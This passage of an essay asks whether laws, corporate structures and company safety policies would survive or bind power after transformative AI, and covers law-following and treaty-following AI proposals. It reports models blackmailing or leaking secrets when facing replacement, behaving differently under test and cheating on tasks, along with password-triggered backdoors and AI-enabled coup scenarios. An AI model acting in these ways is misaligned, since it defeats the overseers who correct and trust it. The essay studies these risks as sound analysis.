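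Supporters of preemption later offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

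Both state laws were still in force in early December 2026, partly because it is hard to get anything through Congress. They are also mild, because the governors had already removed or vetoed what the industry disliked most. Even if Congress overrides them, they may have helped bring about the federal rules that replace them, since companies facing different laws in different states have more reason to accept a national one.

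### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money but capped what investors could earn. The cap was 100 times their investment for the first investors and lower for later ones. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

The board's control failed an early test. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and investors had the actual power.

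OpenAI then needed far more money, and new investors made some of it conditional on a conventional structure without caps. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would also have ended the nonprofit's control. Charity law gave a say to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, removing the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

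A rough example shows what the foundation gave up. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, and ignore the right to extra shares:

- **If the company pays out $1 trillion in total**, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and now gets $260 billion.
- **If it pays out $5 trillion**, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion and now gets $1.3 trillion.

With these numbers, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once the total passes about $1.35 trillion. The caps were a promise about what would happen if AI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, and OpenAI removed them after investors had begun to take that possibility seriously.

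The attorneys general did secure conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. But at first seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising a board they belonged to. OpenAI agreed to reduce the overlap slightly within a year.

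Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding promises. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it before any trial. The attorneys general had more influence than Musk's lawsuit because OpenAI wanted their agreement in advance.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

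### Safety policies that companies write for themselves

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models by how dangerous they would be with safeguards in place, and promised that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The April 2025 version instead required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It added that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

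The first change is partly a matter of wording, since both versions take safeguards into account. The second makes OpenAI's promise depend on how its least careful serious rival behaves.

Anthropic made a similar move. In September 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers in the lead. Finland and its neighbours had left the landmine ban for a related reason, because it restrained them but not Russia. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on its models' risks, which gave outsiders more information.

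SB 53 now lets California fine large developers for not following the current version of these policies. A developer can still rewrite its policy, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Which form was easiest to undo?

| Legal form | Whose agreement the change needed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | One day |
| EU statute | The European Parliament and member governments | Eight months from proposal to law |
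| State statutes | Congress, to override them | No success in eighteen months |
| Corporate structure | OpenAI's board and major investors and, in practice, two attorneys general | Ten months from announcement to completion |
| Voluntary policy | The company | Whenever it chose |

The executive order was the easiest to abolish. Trump needed nobody's consent, owed nothing to the people who had wanted the order, and had campaigned against it. Like most executive orders, it gave no one a right to sue to keep it. A company can change a voluntary policy just as freely, but the managers who adopted the policy usually have to explain the change to staff and customers who remember the original. That may be why OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their policies instead of scrapping them.

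Statutes and the corporate structure lasted better because changing them required agreement from people with different interests. Those people could preserve part of a promise, if not all of it, as the attorneys general did with the nonprofit's control.

The form of a commitment is not the whole explanation, though. Presidents often issue orders because they can't get a law through Congress, so an order tends to start with less support than a statute. Five or six cases over three years are too few to separate the effect of a commitment's form from that of its content or its opponents. Some revisions were also improvements. Few people would want the EU to have kept its original list of bans just for the sake of durability, and starting the high-risk duties before the standards were written might have cost companies a great deal without making people much safer.

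The largest transfer of power in any of these cases was an American election, after which courts, state governments and the companies' owners all kept their powers. The EU's high-risk duties are now due to start in December 2027, and companies have a year to seek a further delay.

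## Would laws made before transformative AI bind whoever holds power after it?

It can take ten years to win a law, and some people expect AI to transform the world sooner than that. In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who both work mainly on AI, concluded that animal campaigners should count the effects of a law or pledge after that transformation as about zero, unless they have a specific reason to expect it to survive. One of their examples was a McDonald's pledge on cage-free eggs, because by then there might be no McDonald's, and perhaps no egg farming either.

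Vaintrob and West reject the common reply that even a small chance of shaping such a large future justifies the work, because they think a surviving rule could easily do harm. A law on how to treat farmed hens, for example, might keep egg farming going after it would otherwise have died out.

They do expect some law to last, and write that parts of US law are unusually likely to survive. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and they worry that a rule of this kind, perhaps with AI enforcing it, could keep farms in business after people stop eating meat. Expecting such rules to last fits poorly with assigning good laws zero value. If a purchasing programme can outlast the transition because it has an agency, a budget and a farm lobby behind it, a protective law with similar support might too. Few animal protection laws have that support, which is a better reason for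 pessimism than the strangeness of the future.

### From 37 years to nine

In an earlier estimate of the value of one charity's work in Poland, corporate pledges stayed relevant for a median of 37 years. In Vaintrob and West's revised curve, the median is nine. They mention a simple model in which 10% of the remaining value disappears each year, but that alone would give a median of 6.6 years, and the ordinary reasons for pledges to lapse would shorten it further. A median of nine years implies a loss of about 7.4% a year. Nine may instead be an average, because at 10% a year a pledge lasts nine full years on average. Vaintrob and West call the curve oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it.

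Either rate is at least twice the 3.6% a year at which constitutions have ended. A constant rate is also an odd way to represent a transition, because the danger should be greatest while power is changing hands, and a law that survived that period might then last a long time. A constant rate leaves out that possibility, which matters most to anyone hoping for lasting influence.

Readers disagreed mainly about how strange the world would become. One listed six possible worlds in 2050. The McDonald's pledge would be irrelevant if there were no physical humans, if food had changed completely or if people no longer wanted McDonald's. It could still matter if McDonald's survived the upheaval, if AI turned out to be more like the internet, or if highly capable AI never arrived. West answered that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop such pledges, and that upheaval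 of the entire global order would give them a stronger excuse. Another reader put the chance of a world without physical humans at about 65%, mostly because of possible extinction.

Campaigners will find it harder to answer a different objection, that if AI makes people very rich, they may happily pay extra for cage-free eggs with or without a pledge. The pledge would then survive without having changed anything.

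*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* surveys what campaigners could do instead. They could:

- concentrate on quick results;
- prepare for particular changes, for example by heading off an EU ban on cultivated meat that might last decades;
- build up money and skills to use later;
- try to make AI systems, or the people who control them, care about animals;
- switch to protecting AI systems that might suffer;
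- work on making AI safe for all sentient beings.

Its author is least optimistic about aiming for quick results, because abolishing factory farming before the transition could matter far more than sparing animals a few years of suffering. This reasoning depends on abolition lasting through the transition, and Vaintrob and West doubt that kind of persistence.

### When rulers no longer need people

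Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this need may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and ran its police and army, its government could end up in the same position.

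The oil comparison offers some encouragement. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some loss of dependence on taxpayers. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians for nearly everything besides revenue.

Even a small chance that each official will refuse can make an illegal order hard to carry out. Suppose an order needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If AI that always complies replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. Developers could train the AI to refuse illegal orders too, but copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, so whoever controls the training could decide in advance which they do.

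Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in 2025 how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. A head of state or a company could deploy AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

A constitution could stop restraining a ruler even if AI left resistance some chance of success. In Weingast's example, a ruler gets 2 by respecting everyone's rights and 8 by abusing them successfully, and united resistance always brings the ruler down. Suppose instead that united resistance works with probability *q*, and that people who resist and fail suffer both the abuse and the losses from resisting.

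- Against united resistance, abuse is worth 8 × (1 − *q*) to the ruler, which is more than 2 whenever *q* is below 75%.
- A group that expects the other to resist gets 1 + 6*q* by joining in and 2 by giving in, so it joins whenever *q* is above about 17%.

Between 17% and 75%, people would still rise up and the ruler would take the risk anyway, so violence is likely. With these numbers, the rule stops being self-enforcing well before people stop defending it.

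Governments have made some commitments to keep humans involved in the use of force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that US policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that such weapons must operate under a responsible human chain of command. But the word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion, and they will be under pressure to use less human judgment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper.

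The same paper suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, and asks whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. A promise to keep people like Petrov in place would come under the same pressure as the landmine ban, because a country that kept it could fall behind one that did not.

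### Who might hold power

An existing government that simply adds AI to its powers would, like an incumbent in a settled state, have little need to repeal most laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what to enact and even what the law is. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that can replace human labour generally would entrench existing powers and weaken their reasons to care about people. Old laws might therefore stay in force longer than the historical rates suggest, yet protect people less. The historical comparison fails because even the strongest past incumbents, such as Vargas in Brazil, needed soldiers and officials who could turn against them.

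The East India Company is the best known of the few companies that have governed a country. It won control of Bengal by force, but in 1765 it accepted a grant from the Mughal emperor to collect taxes there. It kept the emperor's name on its coins until 1835, and its courts applied a modified form of Islamic criminal law for decades. A dominant AI company might likewise find it convenient to govern through the laws it inherited. But the East India Company depended on Britain for its charter and military support, so Parliament could regulate it and, in 1858, end its rule. AI companies also depend on governments, since their data centres stand on some state's territory. That check would weaken if the government came to rely on the company's AI for defence.

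If a small group seizes power, coups are the obvious comparison. A coup has roughly doubled a constitution's risk of ending, and new rulers have usually kept the ordinary law while dropping the rights that limited them. But juntas often fall to the next group of officers, and they seek judges' approval because their own officials and foreign governments care about it. A group with a loyal AI army would have less reason to fear being overthrown and less need for judges' approval, and it could also last much longer. The Fifteenth Amendment went largely unenforced in the South for decades, then mattered again because politics changed. A dormant right might never be revived under a regime that nobody could remove.

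A rival state that took a decisive lead in AI would be something like an occupying power. Most occupations since 1789 left the local constitution in place, and several of the occupiers that did change one focused on a few clauses that served their interests. But those occupiers needed local people to run the country, and most eventually left. A state with far better AI might not need to occupy anyone. Other countries' domestic laws would never have bound it, and it could leave them in place while ignoring any treaty that limited its own AI.

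Of those who might hold power after transformative AI, AI systems themselves are the hardest to match with a historical precedent. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under existing law AI systems have neither rights nor duties and are the property of the companies that make them. A law made today therefore applies to the company, and it has nobody to bind if the company loses control of its systems. The nearest precedents may be conquests by outsiders who shared no legal system with the conquered. *The case for AI property rights* contrasts India, where some royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948, with Tasmania, where colonists killed or removed almost the whole native population. But those conquerors arrived with laws of their own, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing and deploy them in companies that already run on contracts.

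### Would property rights survive?

Most of the debate about whether existing law would survive transformative AI concerns property. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AI outcompetes people economically, humanity's entire stake in the future will depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights. Shares will be worth something only if companies still honour them, and governments can pay people an income only if they can still tax AI. He therefore wants AI systems to have good reasons to stay within the legal system.

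Patel compares this with American workers on six-figure incomes, who he says give up about a fifth of their pay to support the old. They accept this because paying is easier than leaving the country or becoming an outlaw, though they might leave if the rate were 99%. The comparison leaves out that retired people can vote and that workers expect to retire themselves. One critic could think of almost no group that had lost all its economic power but kept its political power.

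Property would also protect only people who own some. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that the share of income going to owners of capital could rise greatly, even if many well-paid jobs remained. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that everyone's savings would then grow at the same rate and nobody could get ahead by working, so today's distribution of wealth would be frozen.

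Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that a treaty in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce each small trade, however, and both sides have something to lose if trading stops. In their example, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more from trading than it would have from a successful attack.

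This calculation treats a trade years from now as worth the same as one today. If future trades are worth less, adding more of them can make up the difference only when the discount per trade is very low, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That is a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only 0.7% a year with one a month. The case for peace therefore depends on trade being frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

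It also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI is better at every task. An AI system that is short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, who do not run on chips, and keeping its own chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it has a strong incentive to take the power supply for itself.

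Guive Assadi, author of *The case for AI property rights*, thinks human property rights could last even when human labour is worthless. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that property rights are so useful for coordination that very capable AI systems would want them too. If some of these systems robbed humans, each would have to wonder whether it was next. Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in private and state wealth. The other 49 states could change the law and take it all, but then nobody would feel that their own property was safe.

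Assadi accepts that this would fail if one AI system got so far ahead that it needed nobody else, and gives a 5–10% chance to the self-improvement spiral most likely to cause that. It would also fail if AI systems could coordinate perfectly without property rights, or if they agreed that only AI systems can own things.

That last danger looks serious because property owners do not always feel threatened when a government seizes the property of a clearly defined group. The victors of the First World War allowed the seizure of German nationals' property abroad, and other people's property rights survived. Humans are as clearly defined a group as German nationals. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that mixed groups of humans and AI systems are as likely to oppose each other as humans are to oppose AI systems. This reply is more convincing if AI systems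 enter the economy gradually and in many different firms.

The essay *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that human property rights would bind a vastly more powerful AI. It argues that property has always rested on force, and that such an AI would have no more reason to respect human titles than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. AI systems might well respect each other's property but not ours, and they could get people to sign everything away in legal contracts. Even a benevolent AI would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

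The writer Scott Alexander replied that the old order could carry over if AI follows the specification its company gives it, which would probably tell it to obey national law. Politicians and the owners of AI companies have a stake in the existing system, and there may not be time to design another. Others objected that current models already cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications.

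The two sides mostly imagine different successors. Alexander describes an existing state or company whose AI obeys it, while the essay describes AI that answers to nobody. Even if the optimists are right about property, their reasons do not extend to most other laws. AI systems might want secure property for themselves, but they would gain nothing similar from a privacy law or a ban on cages.

### An estimate for one law

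For a law to protect someone after the transition, the legal order has to continue, the text has to stay in it, those in power have to obey it, and the thing it protects has to exist. The probability of meeting all four conditions is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met.

The table applies this to a ban on caging hens and a law against searching private messages without a warrant, both ten years after the transition. All the inputs are illustrative guesses. The last two columns show how much each answer changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

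| Condition | Guess | Range | Hen law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order continues | 60% | 30–90% | 4–11% | 11–34% |
| Text kept | 80% | 60–95% | 5–9% | 17–27% |
| Rule obeyed | 50% | 10–90% | 1–13% | 5–41% |
| Farmed hens still exist | 30% | 5–80% | 1–19% | – |
| Private messages still exist | 95% | 80–100% | – | 19–24% |
| **All four conditions** | | | **7%** | **23%** |

The answer depends most on whether anyone still farms hens for the hen law, and on whether those in power obey for the privacy law. A 50% chance of obedience may be too high for a rule that restrains them directly. For both laws, obedience matters much more than whether the text stays on the books, although the text's survival is easiest to measure.

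The product leaves out laws that survive the end of the legal order, as France's Civil Code did several times. If there is a 50% chance that the new rulers keep the hen law after a collapse, and a 30% chance that they obey it if they keep it, this adds 40% × 50% × 30% × 30%, or about 2 percentage points, and brings the total to 9%.

The law's real effect is smaller, because hens might have been free of cages anyway. If that is true in half of the cases where the law holds, the chance that the law makes the difference falls to about 4.5%. If the protection then lasts 200 years, that chance is worth nine years of certain protection, roughly what the law might achieve before a transition nine years away. But a 4.5% chance that the same law keeps egg farming alive for those 200 years, when it would otherwise have ended, could cancel the gain. It is therefore reasonable to count the later effects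 as zero for a law that might backfire in this way, but much harder to justify doing so for the privacy law.

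## Could AI systems be used to enforce commitments indefinitely?

Commitments have always depended on people to keep them, and people die, change their minds and lose power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this dependence. It defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution run by such systems, it argues, could pursue almost any goal its founders chose, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper argues that such institutions will become feasible, but leaves open whether anyone will create one. If it is right, the lifespans of past constitutions may be a poor guide to how long future ones could last.

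### How such an institution would last

Written rules leave gaps. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing, along with the text, an AI system that has spent a long time learning how the founders would want hard cases decided. When a new case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of that system and ask it.

Digital copying could keep the stored mind exact. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of losing any given digit between checks, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and restores the majority version at each check, the chance of a lasting error in that digit is about 0.03% per check. With eleven copies, it is less than one in a billion. The copies have to be far apart so that no single earthquake or attack can damage most of them at once.

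But a system that stays in use has to keep learning about the world, and its goals might shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give little power to systems that have been running for a long time. The institution would often reset its systems to a tested state, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and put important decisions to several copies that had been given the arguments in different orders. If a line of thought repeatedly led copies to disagree, a very cautious institution could forbid them from pursuing it.

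Without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite. Extending a regime much further would mostly require preventing coups, revolts and invasions. An automated army could not desert its ruler as soldiers can, and AI systems could monitor everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues deal with invasions by assuming that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically.

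MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, applies this reasoning to a constitution. Whoever held power would:

- build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
- let it run the country, or build all military and police systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to it;
- store copies of it in several places;
- reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems doing the enforcing still have the same goals.

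MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The arrangement could become permanent in stages. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If their risk of losing power is 20% in the first period and halves in each later one, their chance of never losing it is about 65%. If the risk stays at 20% in every period, that chance falls towards zero. Constitutions have shown at most a modest drop in risk during their first fifty years, so the argument depends on AI making the risk fall faster.

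### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a less ambitious proposal that would leave people in charge. It argues that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should serve their employers loyally but refuse to break the law for them. An AI agent may lack the conscience or fear of prison that leads some officials to refuse illegal orders, so its designers would have to build that refusal in. Congress could, for example, require the government to run its agents only on chips that block any agent not certified as law-following.

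An agent could decide whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a president. American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could make agents refuse to follow them. The proposal could also let one judge redirect every agent in the government with a single ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

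A coup would be a harder test, because an agent that followed its predictions of court rulings would have obeyed almost every successful junta in Mahmud's survey of coup cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent assume, when predicting a ruling, that it could bribe or intimidate the judges itself. Designers could also tell it to disregard rulings that anyone else had obtained by intimidation. With that instruction, it would have followed the Nigerian Supreme Court's 1970 ruling against the junta and ignored the judges when they backed down after the junta's decree. In Madagascar in 2025, it would have had to decide how freely the court acted when it gave the colonel the president's powers.

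The agents' predictions about how the courts would respond to a coup could also be self-fulfilling, as in Weingast's game. A new regime would be in control whenever the AI agents running the army and the civil service obeyed it. If the agents expected the courts to accept the coup, they would obey, and the courts would then have an effective government to recognise. If they expected the courts to reject it, they would refuse, and the coup would collapse. Whoever designed the agents could therefore decide in advance whether a coup would succeed.

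Designers could instead tell agents to recognise a new constitution only if its framers had followed the old one's rules. Such agents would have refused to help Vargas impose his 1937 constitution in Brazil. They would also have rejected the United States Constitution, whose framers broke the existing rules. They might have accepted Hitler's Enabling Act, because it passed by the required majority.

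A reader of O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 3* (2022) pointed out that a law-abiding AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, and asked whose law such systems should follow. O'Keefe replied that nobody was close to settling which country's law would apply.

### Treaties built into AI systems

The same post is about promises that people make before AGI exists and must keep afterwards. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits and adopt common safety measures, so that neither needs to race. One company later tells its AI to enrich its shareholders. The AI secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to the shareholders, so the other company never receives its share. O'Keefe suggests that both companies promise to build only law-abiding agents, instruct those agents to treat the deal as binding, and let a neutral inspector sworn to secrecy check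 them.

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty clauses that might apply, compare plausible readings, and refuse to act if the risk of a breach was too high. Since agents can consult very long documents, negotiators could write much more detailed treaties, with separate rules for individual military bases. But these treaties would not be permanent, because a state could still withdraw and its officials could switch the agents off.

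In MacAskill's stronger version, two countries would build all their military and police systems to uphold their treaty, so neither government could use force to break it. A rising power could then make a promise its rivals would believe, which would solve the commitment problem. With such a treaty, Ukraine might have given up its warheads in return for a guarantee that didn't depend on future Russian leaders keeping their word.

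This works only if each side can verify what the other's systems are built to do. MacAskill thinks that will be possible in principle, once researchers can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Even then, a state could run other agents in hidden data centres, use agents that nominally belong to private firms, or alter a system after the inspectors leave. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could check for alterations by comparing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with an approved version. But developers keep replacing their models, and *Treaty-Following AI* does not settle how each new generation would stay bound by the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off could also apply here, since an inspector who understood an army's AI well enough to trust it might also learn how to defeat it.

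### Do current systems follow written rules?

Legal ability is no longer the main obstacle to using AI to enforce commitments. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup, a prestigious mock-trial competition in international law, and the judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect.

Obedience is harder to ensure. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) state in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that developers do not know how to make agents that reliably act as their users intend. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models used blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In other experiments, AI agents were much more willing than people to cheat when asked, which is worrying if they are to replace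 officials who might refuse.

A model's own account of its reasoning is not reliable evidence either. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which lawyers identify from what states do and regard as binding. The models described this method correctly and gave plausible answers, but when Deeks and Hollis pressed them on how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups. The parties to a treaty might still accept such a system if it kept reaching the right answers in tests. But good test results would be a weak basis for an arrangement meant to last for centuries, because the most important cases might differ greatly from the tests.

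Someone could also plant a flaw that testing cannot find. Finnveden and colleagues note that a system could behave well until it received an input that testers cannot produce but it can easily recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. A person who had chosen those factors in advance could use them as a password. They propose supervising the system closely whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal workings, which again requires the ability to read them.

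Finnveden and colleagues expect the problem to be solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could make do with roughly human-level AI and accept slow, expensive checks. States or companies racing each other could not easily accept those limits. They consider the storage of values and the defence of a dominant institution solid parts of their argument, and are less certain about alignment and drift.

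Even a perfectly obedient system would need a way to interpret the text it enforces. Workshop participants discussed whether such agents should follow the words of a law or its purpose, which can conflict, as they did in the 1928 wiretapping case. Consulting the founders might not help, because Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 over whether the Constitution let Congress charter a national bank. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a tribunal could issue authoritative interpretations for agents to follow. That would let a treaty adapt, but people would again decide what it means.

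### Who would install it?

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country, company or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, because a small lead in AI could quickly grow into a decisive one. Such a power could limit itself with an AGI-enforced constitution, but nobody could force it to. Its weaker rivals would have the least influence over the rules when they most needed protection, so they would do better to insist on the constitution before power shifts. But Finnveden and colleagues caution that AI systems stable enough to enforce it might not exist when AGI first arrives.

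A single country could install such a constitution, but it might then fall behind its rivals, especially if it banned new ideas or technologies to keep its systems' goals fixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, objected that several AI institutions with conflicting values would compete, so natural selection might decide the outcome. The full paper suggests that defence could become so much easier than attack that each institution would survive indefinitely, particularly if they controlled different star systems. MacAskill acknowledges that defenders have had the advantage before, but only temporarily.

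### Locking in mistakes

An institution that could preserve any rule could also preserve a bad one. Norway's 1814 constitution barred Jews from the country, and an AI built to decide cases as the drafters would have wanted might still be enforcing that ban.

Vaintrob and West worry about well-meant agreements as well as cruel ones. A treaty guaranteeing that "historical practices must be allowed to continue" could prolong animal farming after people no longer needed it. They think campaigners should look for opportunities to prevent such clauses, though they have not yet found any concrete opportunities. They are more sceptical of trying to lock in a particular set of values.

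Even a good law could do harm if machines enforced it perfectly. Legislators often expect officials to overlook minor breaches. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report cites research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of Europe's data protection rules. Provisions that officials rarely use would be enforced regularly, including some that legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively.

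Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can change only in a few ways its founders endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. But votes could remove protections as well as correct mistakes. MacAskill argues that after AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. If these systems could vote, their makers could decide the result without breaking any election rules.

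### Would today's laws be included?

MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have secured some of their values for an extremely long time. That would require the United States to develop advanced AI first and the institutions that follow to be based on liberal ideas. Broad principles would then survive, but particular statutes might not. The system's designers would probably start from existing texts, as drafters of constitutions usually do, but they would have little reason to keep the limits on themselves.

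A requirement that government AI agents obey the law would apply today's statutes more directly, provided it took effect before power shifted. The agents would follow whatever law was in force, without anyone having to select each rule again. But O'Keefe and colleagues think obeying every law may be too burdensome, and would prioritize core constitutional and criminal law. A ban on murder would surely qualify, while a ban on caging hens might not. If the hen law did qualify and a later legislature repealed it, the agents would obey the repeal.
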